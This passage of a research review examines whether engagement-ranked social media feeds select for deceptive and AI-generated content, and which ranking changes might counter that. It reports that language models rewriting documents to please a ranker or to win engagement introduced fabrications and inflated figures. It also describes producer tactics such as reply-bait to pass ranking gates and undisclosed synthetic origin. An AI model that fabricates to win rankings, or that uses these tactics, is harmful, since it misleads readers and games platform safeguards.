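| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, but the documents did not become much worse. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. Resemblance to a winner became an even weaker sign of quality than it was at the start, when the highest correlation was only 0.2. The decline was uneven. In news, alignment was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so an experiment that ended then would have shown a rise.

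Rewriting might have weakened the relationship whatever its aim. To check, Gao and colleagues repeated the process in three domains with randomly chosen target features. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when documents moved towards the ranker's preferences. This supports the view that optimising for the ranker caused most of the decline, but the debate comparison is weak because alignment there started at only 0.009 with random targets, so there was less of a relationship to weaken.

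*CHASE* measured quality rather than deception, and the judge saw only the query and the document, so it could easily miss an invented statistic. A separate audit compared 3,472 rewrites with their source versions and found fabrications in 3.4%. Gao and colleagues note that the rewrites did not get worse over time and think accumulated errors are unlikely to explain their results. But errors can still build up in a document at a constant rate, because later rewrites preserve what earlier ones added. A document that never reached the top would be rewritten almost six times in 20 rounds, which at 3.4% per rewrite gives it about an 18% chance of picking up at least one fabrication.

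Some of the instructions invited this. They forbade new facts and quotes, but also told the rewriter to add "direct quotations attributed to experts" if the winning documents contained many quotations. A rewriter with no real quotations could follow only one of these instructions.

### What would count as a live test?

The three main studies optimised for different things, and none of them found that deception itself was what paid.

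| Study | What the system optimised | Who judged success | Rewarded or incidental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Likes, purchases and votes | A language model playing 20 characters | Probably incidental for the added numbers; untested for sales |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Change of opinion | Real people in paid conversations | Probably incidental, since asking for fabrication didn't help |
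| Gao and colleagues | Similarity to top-ranked documents | A language model that ranked documents | Not tested; the few fabrications found may be a side effect of rewriting |

No published study appears to have repeated El and Zou's social media task with real readers. A convincing test would randomly assign accounts on a live platform to a generator trained on that platform's engagement data or to one without that training. The researchers would retrain the engagement-trained generator for several rounds, because a recommender that learns from the new posts may change which posts reach readers. Fact-checkers who didn't know which generator had produced a post would then check all its claims against the source, not only its numbers.

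This would show whether training for engagement makes posts more deceptive, but not why. To find out why, the team would need to show some users a deceptive post and others a version that differed only in the false part. Publishing known falsehoods about health or elections would be hard to justify, so the team could use harmless errors instead, such as the wrong release year for a film. But people may not care enough about these errors for the result to apply to more serious claims.

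Smaller effects require checking more posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, as with Qwen's posts, fact-checkers would need to examine about 500 posts from each generator. For a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, as with Llama's sales pitches, they would need about 36,000 from each. Meta's trial produced some 640,000 ad variants, which would have been enough for either comparison if someone had checked them for accuracy.

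## Which traits should successful synthetic content have, and does it have them?

Until someone runs a live test, posts already in circulation are the best evidence of what engagement-ranked feeds select. If feeds do select for certain traits, successful synthetic posts should share them, and the experiments on retelling, scoring and training suggest which traits to expect. The table lists seven predictions. The last column gives the confidence, based on those experiments alone, that each trait raises a post's reach on a large public feed.

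| Trait | Why it should spread | Evidence for it | Conflicting or missing evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | It holds attention and people remember it | Bad news survived retelling chains | Language models soften hostile text, and tests of real headlines found no average effect | Low |
| Social and identity cues | People like to talk about others and to show which side they are on | Gossip survived chains, and Twitter's ranking amplified hostility to the other side | No training experiment isolated these cues | Medium |
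| Requests to react | Scores count reactions | Facebook texts with "paste if you agree" had two to three times as many copies | X now labels posts that fish for replies, and chains have no buttons to press | Medium |
| No links or sources | A link takes readers out of the feed, and a source lets them check the claim | Attributions soon vanished when Gemini retold texts | Models that cited facts and evidence were more persuasive | Medium |
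| Small distortions of true stories | An extra detail makes a story livelier but leaves it plausible | A trained model raised a death toll from 78 to 80 | People who rewrote news to be interesting made absurd changes, not small ones | Low |
| Hidden synthetic origin | Viewers who suspect nothing have no reason to report a post | Reports count heavily against a post in X's score | Neither chains nor training experiments tested it | Medium |
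| Formats that are easy to vary | A producer can try many versions and repeat the best | The best of many variants beats the best of a few | Too many variants make trials noisy | High |

The experimental results differ most on tone. Of the seven traits, only small distortions and a hidden origin are deceptive in themselves. An honest post can have any of the other five, so finding them in successful posts is evidence that feeds select for engagement, but not that they select for deception.

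### An early case on Facebook

Most of these traits appeared together in the first wave of AI images on Facebook. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines 120 Pages that had each posted at least 50 such images. One picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in one quarter of 2023. Few of the images were labeled as AI-generated. Many commenters thought they were real, and some congratulated a child shown in one image on a painting.

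Pages with no visible connection to each other used the same captions. "Made it with my own hands" appeared under generated wood carvings, ice sculptures and a picture of Jesus as a crab, which drew 209,000 reactions, comments and shares. Posts that began "This is my first cake" and asked viewers to rate it drew over a million interactions in about three months. Page owners who wanted to send people to an ad-filled outside website often put its address in the first comment instead of the post. Several older Pages had switched from posting links to posting images, perhaps because their owners thought the recommender preferred images.

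Facebook had meanwhile given such Pages a larger potential audience. Posts from Pages that users didn't follow rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

The case fits the predictions about social cues, requests, links, hidden origin and easy variation, but it can't show that these traits caused the Pages' success. DiResta and Goldstein found some of the Pages by noticing repeated captions, so the repetition in their sample is partly a result of how they searched. They also had no comparison group of less successful Pages. Some of the Pages' audiences look suspicious too. A touring band's Page with about 9,400 followers changed its name, began posting AI images, and then gained some 300,000 followers in a week.

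### Length, links and requests on LinkedIn

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, from November 2026, makes the missing comparison for text with a much larger sample of 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. The researchers scored each post from 0 to 1 with EditLens, a detector that estimates how heavily AI wrote or edited a text. Recent posts averaged 0.50, compared with 0.39 for posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT, so a difference of 0.1 is slightly smaller than the shift since ChatGPT appeared.

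A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments. The median post had 76 in total, so the gain was about one reaction or comment.

The researchers then measured ten features of each post to see what might explain the gain. For each feature, they estimated how much it changes as the AI score goes from 0 to 1 (a), and how much engagement changes with the feature when the AI score and the other features stay the same (b). The product a × b is the part of the gain attributed to that feature. Engagement is on a logarithmic scale, so the total gain of 0.152 means about 16% more engagement.

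| Feature | a | b | a × b | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of word count) | +0.291 | +0.31 | +0.091 | 59.9% |
| Contains a link | −0.275 | −0.19 | +0.052 | 34.0% |
| Asks for comments, shares or follows (three features) | | | +0.004 | 2.5% |
| Ends with a question | −0.059 | −0.06 | +0.003 | 2.2% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines (three features) | | | −0.005 | −3.2% |
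| Positive tone | −0.015 | +0.30 | −0.005 | −3.1% |
| All ten features | | | +0.140 | 92.4% |

The data fit the prediction about links. Posts with a link got 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without one, and AI-assisted posts had fewer links. But a link on LinkedIn may lead to a job advert rather than a source, and the data don't show whether engagement fell because readers left the site or because LinkedIn showed such posts to fewer people.

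Posts with a request for comments got about 60% more comments, but only 3.1% of posts had one, so requests explain very little of the advantage of AI-assisted posts. The requests also seem to come more from certain authors' habits than from the AI tools. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores asked for comments in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the lowest fifth, but authors whose AI use rose during the study asked for comments, shares or follows about as often as before, in 6.7% of posts compared with 6.9%.

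Length mattered most, and none of the seven predictions covers it. On LinkedIn, a post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement, and making a post longer with a generator takes almost no extra effort. The study left out posts under 50 words, so this finding doesn't apply to one-line jokes.

The LinkedIn study can't establish causes, and it measured AI assistance, not deception. Nobody checked whether the posts were true.

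AI also looks less successful when different authors are compared. Authors whose average AI score was 0.1 higher got about 1% less total engagement, after controlling for follower counts where these were available, though they got 13% more comments. This may help explain a contrary result from the blogging site Medium. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already* (2024) found that articles a detector classed as AI-written averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for the rest, and had fewer likes and comments in every follower group. It also compared different authors, so the gap may reflect who used AI as much as how readers reacted to it. The type of comparison matters for selection because producers who study their own results would see AI doing well, while those who look to the most successful accounts might not.

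### Tone and identity

On LinkedIn, a post one standard deviation more positive than another by the same author got about 13% more engagement. AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than other posts, so their tone slightly reduced their engagement.

Drolsbach and colleagues found that negative misleading posts on X got 27% more reposts than neutral ones but 10% fewer impressions, while positive ones got about 14% more reposts. AI-made posts were less often negative than other misleading posts (61% compared with 72%) and more often about entertainment (19% compared with 10%), yet they spread further. Both negative and positive emotion seem to help misleading posts get reposted, and AI-made posts don't need to be negative to do well.

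Hostile identity cues can still draw a large audience. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found AI-generated TikTok videos of violence against migrants that had almost 8.5 million views. In one, someone threatens small boats with a rocket launcher. Eleven accounts that posted racist AI videos also had active listings in TikTok's shop. One that had posted a clip of soldiers firing at a dinghy sold iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies, and its owner would have earned up to 20% commission on each sale.

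Milder social cues are probably more common. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) examined text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found that machine-written text tended to express warmth and raise other people's status. The machine-written text drew about as much engagement as human text, and in a few cases more. AI assistants typically write this way, so the warmth may come from how developers trained the models rather than from selection by Reddit's users.

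### Likes without discussion

Misleading posts can succeed by provoking different reactions. Chrysidis and colleagues collected posts with corrective notes from X (66,135 image cases and 86,131 video cases) and sorted them into AI-made, edited and miscaptioned material. Miscaptioned material is genuine pictures or footage with a false description.

The table shows each category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. Viral posts are the top 1% each month by combined likes, reposts and replies.

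| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

To separate active from passive reactions, Chrysidis and colleagues calculated an index for each post:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above that month's average, calculated on logarithms so that a few posts with very high counts don't dominate. A post one standard deviation above average in likes, with average reposts and replies, scores −2. A post one standard deviation above average in both reposts and replies, with average likes, scores +2. Miscaptioned posts consistently had a higher median score than AI-made ones. People can argue about what a real photograph shows, but they may like a striking generated picture and scroll on.

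The table's results depend partly on how the index counts reactions. Likes are far more common than other reactions (seven times as common as reposts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data), so a category that draws likes will reach the top 1% more easily than one that draws replies. X's August 2026 score gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, and an index with those weights might rank the three categories differently.

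Some of the passivity may come from the subjects and accounts involved. In the data Drolsbach and colleagues studied, AI-made posts averaged 40% more impressions, 48% more likes and 17% more reposts than other misleading posts. Per impression, they had about 5% more likes but 17% fewer reposts. After controls for topic, tone, type of media and account, their advantage in reposts was slightly larger than their advantage in impressions, so the shortfall in reposts per impression disappeared.

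### Hidden origins and small distortions

AI-made images on X circulated for a median of 11.7 hours before anyone wrote a note about them, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. Fakes that are harder to recognise may therefore spread uncorrected for longer. Once a note existed, users agreed more readily about AI-made material. Among videos, 36% of AI-made posts received a note whose raters reached a consensus, compared with 30% of miscaptioned posts.

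However, the posts that spread were not especially convincing. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how believable each post was, and 77% of AI-made posts got the lowest of three ratings, compared with 62% of the others. Posts with higher ratings got fewer likes and impressions. The researchers had told the model that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered the ratings.

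Another limitation of both studies of X is that they identified AI-made posts through users' notes, so a fake that nobody recognised is missing from the AI-made category or from the data altogether. Those unrecognised fakes would best test the prediction. Automatic detectors don't solve this problem. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors, and all of them caught a smaller share of AI-made images from late 2025 than from early 2023. For the detector that caught the most overall, the share fell from 82% to 62%.

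TikTok producers often don't disclose that their videos are AI-made. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) monitored 354 accounts that post almost nothing but AI-made videos and have over 4.5 billion views between them. About 55% of the posts had neither an AI label nor any mention of AI in the caption. Among posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one near the top that mentioned AI or questioned whether the video was real. Viewers of the other posts may still have known the videos were AI-made, since few people would bother to point this out when a video is obviously artificial, such as one of a talking vegetable. Non-disclosure is therefore common in successful content, but none of this evidence shows that it increases reach. Experiments that add labels to some posts are a better test.

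Small distortions are even harder to study this way. Miscaptioned material comes closest, because it changes only the picture's description. It was by far the largest category on X but was slightly less common among viral posts. It may be abundant only because a false caption takes seconds to write. In text, few people would write a note to correct a death toll that is off by two, so data from such notes can't show whether small errors of that kind spread.

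### Formats that are easy to vary

About two thirds of the 354 TikTok accounts (233) kept to one kind of video and posted it repeatedly with slight variations. The ten most viewed accounts made most of their videos from the same prompt or a slightly edited one. Their subjects were mostly cute or sensational, such as animals and toddlers. The top account gained 98 million views in a month.

Posting more did not guarantee more views. No account was in the top ten for both uploads and views. One account uploaded 167 videos in a month and averaged 915 views per video. Among active accounts, the correlation between uploads and views was 0.20, so the number of uploads explained only about 4% of the variation in views. We would expect this if chance largely determines which variants succeed and most fail.

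The prediction fits these accounts, but Stanusch and colleagues' sampling method favours it. They used a TikTok account to like AI videos, which led TikTok to recommend more like them, and then collected those recommendations. They also don't report whether accounts with one format did better than the 67 that tried several.

Some producers copy other people's posts instead of generating their own. *Impression Zombies* (Uehara and Murayama, 2026) describes accounts that appeared on X after it began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. These accounts duplicate posts or leave irrelevant replies under popular ones. Uehara and Murayama found 993 of them among the accounts that had replied to 101 very popular Japanese posts. The 993 accounts averaged 43 posts a day, compared with 14 for the others, and seldom posted links because they earned money from views on X itself. The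 Facebook spammers earned theirs on outside websites, so they still needed a link and moved it to the comments. Leaving out links can therefore suit one producer and hinder another, depending on where the money comes from.

### Producers' goals and platform niches

Acerbi generalizes from differences of this kind, arguing that researchers pay too much attention to what audiences like and too little to what producers want, which may be a good reputation, standing in a group, a part in a shared joke, or income. A warning may circulate because sharing it makes people look alert, not because readers especially like threats. Producers who depend on subscriptions would probably follow their readers' norms more closely than producers who want broad reach.

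The traits that succeed should then vary between communities. Acerbi expects professional communities to reward accuracy and expertise, because colleagues can judge the content and mistakes damage reputations. He cites a study of archaeologists on X, where posts about good news and professional achievements did better than negative or confrontational ones. Archaeologists and political activists use the same recommender and buttons on X, so the difference probably comes from the audience and what the posters want.

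Science Feedback's audit of European platforms supports the general idea. Fact-checkers rated 60% of the sampled posts on LinkedIn credible, compared with 24% on TikTok, and found very little misinformation on LinkedIn. They looked for the same five topics on every platform, so LinkedIn's good record isn't simply a result of users talking about work. On X, the audiences of unreliable accounts grew about 3.5 times as fast as those of credible accounts, while most other platforms showed no significant difference.

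The predictions that depend least on an audience's taste hold up best against Acerbi's challenge. A format that is easy to vary saves any producer effort. It also lets other people join in, which is how Acerbi explains the success of memes. Leaving out links suits most producers who want reactions on the platform. Asking for reactions should help producers who want visibility but harm those who want to look serious. Negative tone and attacks on outsiders should fail in many professional communities, and small distortions should be risky wherever readers know the subject.

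Professional communities may still be vulnerable to deception. A producer who wants to deceive professionals has good reason to imitate expertise, perhaps with a long, calm and confident post that gives no sources. AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn tended to be longer and have fewer links, and such posts did well, but nobody has checked whether their authors had the knowledge they claimed.

Acerbi also doubts that any list of traits can predict success. In the studies he reviews, models of engagement explain about 10 to 20% of the variation between posts, and sometimes much less. Similarly, in the LinkedIn study, the AI score, length, tone, links and a few other measures explained about 6% of the variation among posts by the same author. In another of the study's models, lasting differences between authors accounted for 69% of the variation that remained after the controls. Follower counts were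 missing for most posts, so much of that 69% may reflect audience size.

Selection across many posts can be strong even when predictions about single posts are weak. In the earlier example with 10,000 variants, predictions with a correlation of 0.3 explained only 9% of the variation in appeal, yet they more than doubled the expected appeal of the winner. Effects can also be strong within communities but cancel out across a platform. Suppose hostile posts get 20% more engagement than others in political communities and 20% less in professional ones. If the two kinds of community are equally large, a model of the whole platform will find almost no effect of hostility, even though hostile posts may be becoming more common in political communities and rarer in professional ones.

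## Which changes to ranking would stop favouring deception?

A platform has little influence over what its users react to, but it decides how much each reaction adds to a post's reach, so it can change which traits increase reach. In the earlier formula, a post's score was a × surprise + b × deceptiveness. A platform that stops rewarding surprise (a = 0) also removes the advantage that deceptive posts get from being surprising, and it can do this without knowing which posts are deceptive. Any advantage from deceptiveness itself (the b term) is harder to remove, because the score must then use some information about whether a post is true. Most of the rankings that researchers have tested use no such information.

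### A gate for effortful reactions

X adds up the reactions it predicts, so likes can make up for missing replies. Li and Gao propose multiplying the sum by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the model predicts few replies and quotes:

gated score = S ÷ (1 + e^((θ − S_slow)/s))

S is the usual sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. A post whose S_slow equals the threshold θ keeps half its score. The scale s sets how sharply that fraction falls as S_slow drops below θ.

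Take posts A and B from the earlier example, with the 2023 weights, and suppose that θ is 0.15 and s is 0.01.

| | S | S_slow | Gate | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Post B | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

B now ranks first, which under a plain sum would have required a much higher reply weight.

Li and Gao ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through their simulator 100 times under each rule. Compared with the plain sum, the gate lowered the average exposure of low-credibility posts by about 38 views relative to high-credibility ones. Two other formulas that require effortful reactions lowered it by 16 and 3 views. A mid-range post in the simulation gets about 101 views. Low-credibility posts already got fewer views than high-credibility ones in the simulator, so the gate widened the gap, although Li and Gao describe it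 as narrowing one.

Changing the weights alone had much less effect than the gate. Of 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among replies, quotes, retweets and likes, 74.3% helped low-credibility posts. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9% of the gate's effect. The best set achieved 74.6% of it, but counted only quotes, which would give users a very different feed. Among weights that kept the order of posts close to X's, the best achieved 24.3%.

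The gate alone has a modest effect. With a threshold of 2, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by 8.1%. Li and Gao's figures imply that this share fell from about 44% to 41% of the exposure that went to labelled posts, which would lower the selection term by three to four percentage points. Thresholds are higher in the simulator than in the example because the simulator's ranker predicts far more replies.

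Even that may be too optimistic, because the gate mostly reordered posts in the middle of the ranking and left the top tenth the same. On X, a tenth of the labelled posts received nearly all the impressions. If those are largely the posts with the highest scores, reordering the middle would change very little of what people see.

A more serious problem is that the gate doesn't demote false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They also looked at 851 posts that X users had written corrective notes about. These posts relied less on likes and retweets than similar posts without notes, perhaps because people argue with dubious claims. So although the gate works against unreliable publishers, it slightly favours misleading posts, if anything.

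Li and Gao multiplied the gated score by g^η to target false claims. The number g falls from 1 towards 0 as a text classifier rates a post more likely to be misleading, and the exponent η sets how much that rating counts. If g is 0.1, a post keeps 10% of its score when η is 1 and 71% when η is 0.15. An η of 0.15 moved misleading posts down significantly more than others and preserved nearly all of the gate's effect on posts that depend on likes and retweets. The classifier undid that effect when η was 1. Li and Gao trained the classifier on only the 400 rated posts and present it as a proof of concept.

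### Passing the gate with bait

The simulation kept the posts fixed and never retrained the ranker. On a real platform, producers whose posts fell just short of the threshold would have a strong reason to seek more replies. Suppose the maker of post A adds a provocative question that raises its predicted reply rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. The post's gated score would rise from 0.04 to 0.19, nearly five times as high. Under a plain sum, the same question would raise the score by only 13%.

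Li and Gao expect the gate to be harder to manipulate than a plain sum because replies take more work to fake than likes. But generators can now write replies with little effort, and a producer can get real ones by making people angry. 404 Media quotes Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, who wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, because angry replies led X to show people more of the same. X had responded by boosting predicted replies 15-fold on posts by friends. A gate could similarly count only friends' replies, which are harder to get through baiting, but it would then hold back posts from every unknown account, honest or not.

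X's labels for posts that fish for replies would have more effect if combined with a gate. Under a plain sum, a labelled post would lose only its points for replies and, according to Mick, for clicks. With a gate, it would also lose most of its other points, unless it drew many quotes. Producers would then try to provoke replies in ways that don't get labelled.

X has also written a rule based on the mix of reactions but has not switched it on. According to Mick, it would impose a 70% cut on a stranger's post that gets more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. In Li and Gao's data, posts linking to low-credibility sources averaged 46 retweets per 100 likes, and comparable posts linking to mainstream news averaged 40. Both averages are well above the limit, so the rule would have penalised news in general.

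A threshold can improve what producers make if it measures quality. In the model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, creators have no reason to make an effort when the recommender matches posts to people's interests regardless of quality. Requiring a minimum quality gives them a reason, and a higher minimum for posts shown outside their usual audience makes able creators work harder still. But the recommender in the model can observe quality, whereas a gate can use only predicted replies and quotes.

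### Approval from opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking considers who reacts to a post as well as how many people do, and favours posts that win approval from groups who usually disagree, such as liberals and conservatives. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that designers can either specify the groups in advance or infer them from how people have voted. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the lower of the two groups' approval rates as a simple bridging score. The table applies this score to three hypothetical posts.

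| Post | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report that embarrasses group B | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Insult aimed at group B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Generated portrait of a great-grandmother with her birthday cake | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Bridging ranks the insult far below the other two posts, as intended. But it also moves the generated portrait above the accurate report, because people of all political views like portraits of great-grandmothers.

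Approval across groups is good evidence of truth only if the groups make different mistakes. Suppose each group approves 60% of accurate posts and 30% of false ones. If their judgements are independent, both groups approve 36% of accurate posts and 9% of false ones, so an accurate post is four times as likely as a false one to pass, compared with twice as likely when only one group judges. If both groups fall for the same false posts and like the same accurate ones, the second group's approval adds no evidence. A lie that flatters one party is probably closer to the independent case, since the other party has a reason to check it. The AI-generated pictures of cakes and wood carvings on Facebook are closer to the case where both groups make the same mistakes.

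Some true claims will also do badly. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect claims that people can verify but still dispute. X already uses bridging to decide which user-written notes to publish, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud but only 12.6% of notes on Ukraine and Russia. Differences in the quality of the notes may explain some of that gap.

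*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant association between ambiguity and bridging in four sets of statements from Pol.is, a site where people vote on each other's proposals. This is some evidence that bridging doesn't reward statements vague enough for everyone to agree with. Manipulation is a more serious concern. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that well-placed accounts can influence X's notes by pretending to agree across party lines.

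### Trials that measured hostility

Most field trials of alternative rankings have measured how people feel about their political opponents. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking algorithms. William Brady, who also led the earlier study of outrage on Twitter, and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of extreme users. They published the results in *Nature* in May 2026.

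Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, which surprised the researchers. Brady suggests that users saw the arguments these posts started and took them as disapproval.

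The feed that limited extreme users showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable. It is unclear which part of the design was responsible, because descriptions of the feed differ. According to Northwestern University, it demoted very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, it only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies, and did not select posts by their content.

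These were accurate beliefs about other users, and the published accounts include no measure of whether people believed false claims. But someone who misjudges what other people think still holds a false belief, and a feed can cause that without showing any false posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer trial. They built a browser extension that changed the posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and tested it on 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants got either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives. The last column shows the effect on an index of hostility towards the other party relative to one's own, in standard deviations.

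| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals take conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
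| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), reduced it by 2.1 points by moving hostile political posts lower in the feed. Stray and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds, or with fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarisation.

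The trial by Stray and colleagues also tested people's knowledge of the news, which is closer to accuracy. None of the rankings improved it significantly, including the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with news. The test might have missed changes in particular false beliefs, but its results give no reason to assume that a less hostile feed leaves people better informed.

Demoting hostility could still reduce the reach of some deceptive posts. McLoughlin and colleagues found that links to low-credibility sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, so a ranking that penalises outrage should somewhat reduce those sources' reach. It would probably do less to limit synthetic content. In the data Drolsbach and colleagues studied, AI-made misleading posts were less often negative than other misleading posts, so they might gain reach relative to them if a platform penalised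 negativity.

### Trials that measured accuracy

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared rankings by their effect on factual judgements. They first had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three of the topics were forecasts that reality would settle within weeks, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then gave their opinion on each topic, read three of the arguments and gave their opinion again. The ranking that chose the arguments differed between groups:

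- Plain engagement ranking chose the posts with the most votes, whether up or down.
- Personalised engagement ranking chose the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- Bridging ranking chose the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- "Intelligence" ranking chose posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had passed over, in the hope of exposing people to inconvenient facts.
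- Random ranking served as the baseline.

To compare the rankings, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants and calculated how much each group's forecasts had improved. The table shows how often a group with the intelligence ranking improved more than a group with another ranking. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Intelligence ranking compared with | Accuracy of the group's average forecast | Average accuracy of individuals |
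|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement ranking | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging ranking | 57% | 59% |
| Plain engagement ranking | 17% | 25% |

The intelligence ranking beat the personalised engagement ranking, which most resembles a real feed, but plain engagement ranking beat both. In the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study's 2026 version, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, Burton describes the intelligence ranking as more accurate than engagement-based ranking. The 2024 results support this only for personalised engagement ranking.

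Plain engagement ranking may have done well because it included posts that many people disliked, so readers saw arguments their own side would have filtered out. It may also have done well by luck, because with three forecasts and three posts for each, a ranking looks good if its posts happen to argue for the outcomes that occurred. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because all the groups for one ranking came from the same 200 or so people.

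Bridging had mixed results even at producing consensus, which is its aim. On the three topics without a right answer, it produced more consensus than personalised engagement ranking in 65% of comparisons, but it did worse than the other three rankings, including random choice.

*Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people learn from others who share their bias. Participants saw 100 green and blue dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. They earned money for correct answers. Some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which tempted them to see more of that colour.

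The first experiment had 40 populations, each with eight groups that took part one after another. In half of the populations, people saw how many members of the previous group had chosen the more popular answer. Participants who were paid for a colour chose it 56.2% of the time when they worked alone and 61.8% when they saw other people's answers. But seeing those answers also raised their accuracy from 60.8% to 64.6%, so hiding them would have made participants less accurate.

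Hardy and colleagues tried to remove the extra bias without losing the accuracy, by resampling the answers before the next group saw them. Each answer gets a weight:

weight = probability of that answer in the wider population ÷ probability that this person would give it

Suppose everyone in a group of eight has a 75% chance of answering "green", compared with 60% in the wider population. A green answer then gets a weight of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 and a blue one 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. If six people answer green and two answer blue, the weights add up to 4.8 and 3.2, so each answer drawn has a 60% chance of being green. The next group sees about five green answers out of eight instead of six.

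They tested this rule in two further experiments. In the first, with 2,464 people, resampling lowered the rate at which participants chose the colour they were paid for from 56.7% to 54.5%, close to the 54.0% of people working alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with resampling and 63.0% without it, not a significant difference. In the second, people who were more biased were more likely to have their answers passed on, somewhat as extreme users are on a feed. Resampling lowered the rate from 57.6% to 54.0%, again with no loss of accuracy.

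The rule requires an estimate of each person's bias but not the right answer, so a platform could use it on questions that nobody can check in time. However, the participants' judgements were honest, if biased. A producer who spreads the same lie from twenty accounts would distort the estimate of what the wider population thinks, and the rule would pass that distortion on. Hardy and colleagues also acknowledge that political opinions may be harder to shift than judgements about dots.

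### What platforms and producers would do

A platform that earns money from engagement will want to know how a new ranking affects use. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the five rankings taken together reduced active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Apparently X's own ranking wasn't maximising the time people spent there. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to bridging as defined above, was an exception and reduced time on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, is unknown.

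The evidence on whether people like these feeds is mixed. Stray and colleagues found that participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially with added news and posts that challenged stereotypes. On Bluesky, people whose feed limited extreme users reported after the election that they enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement feed did. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, the personalised engagement feed led to the least accurate forecasts but got the most upvotes and the highest ratings for insight, so a platform that relied on user ratings would have kept it.

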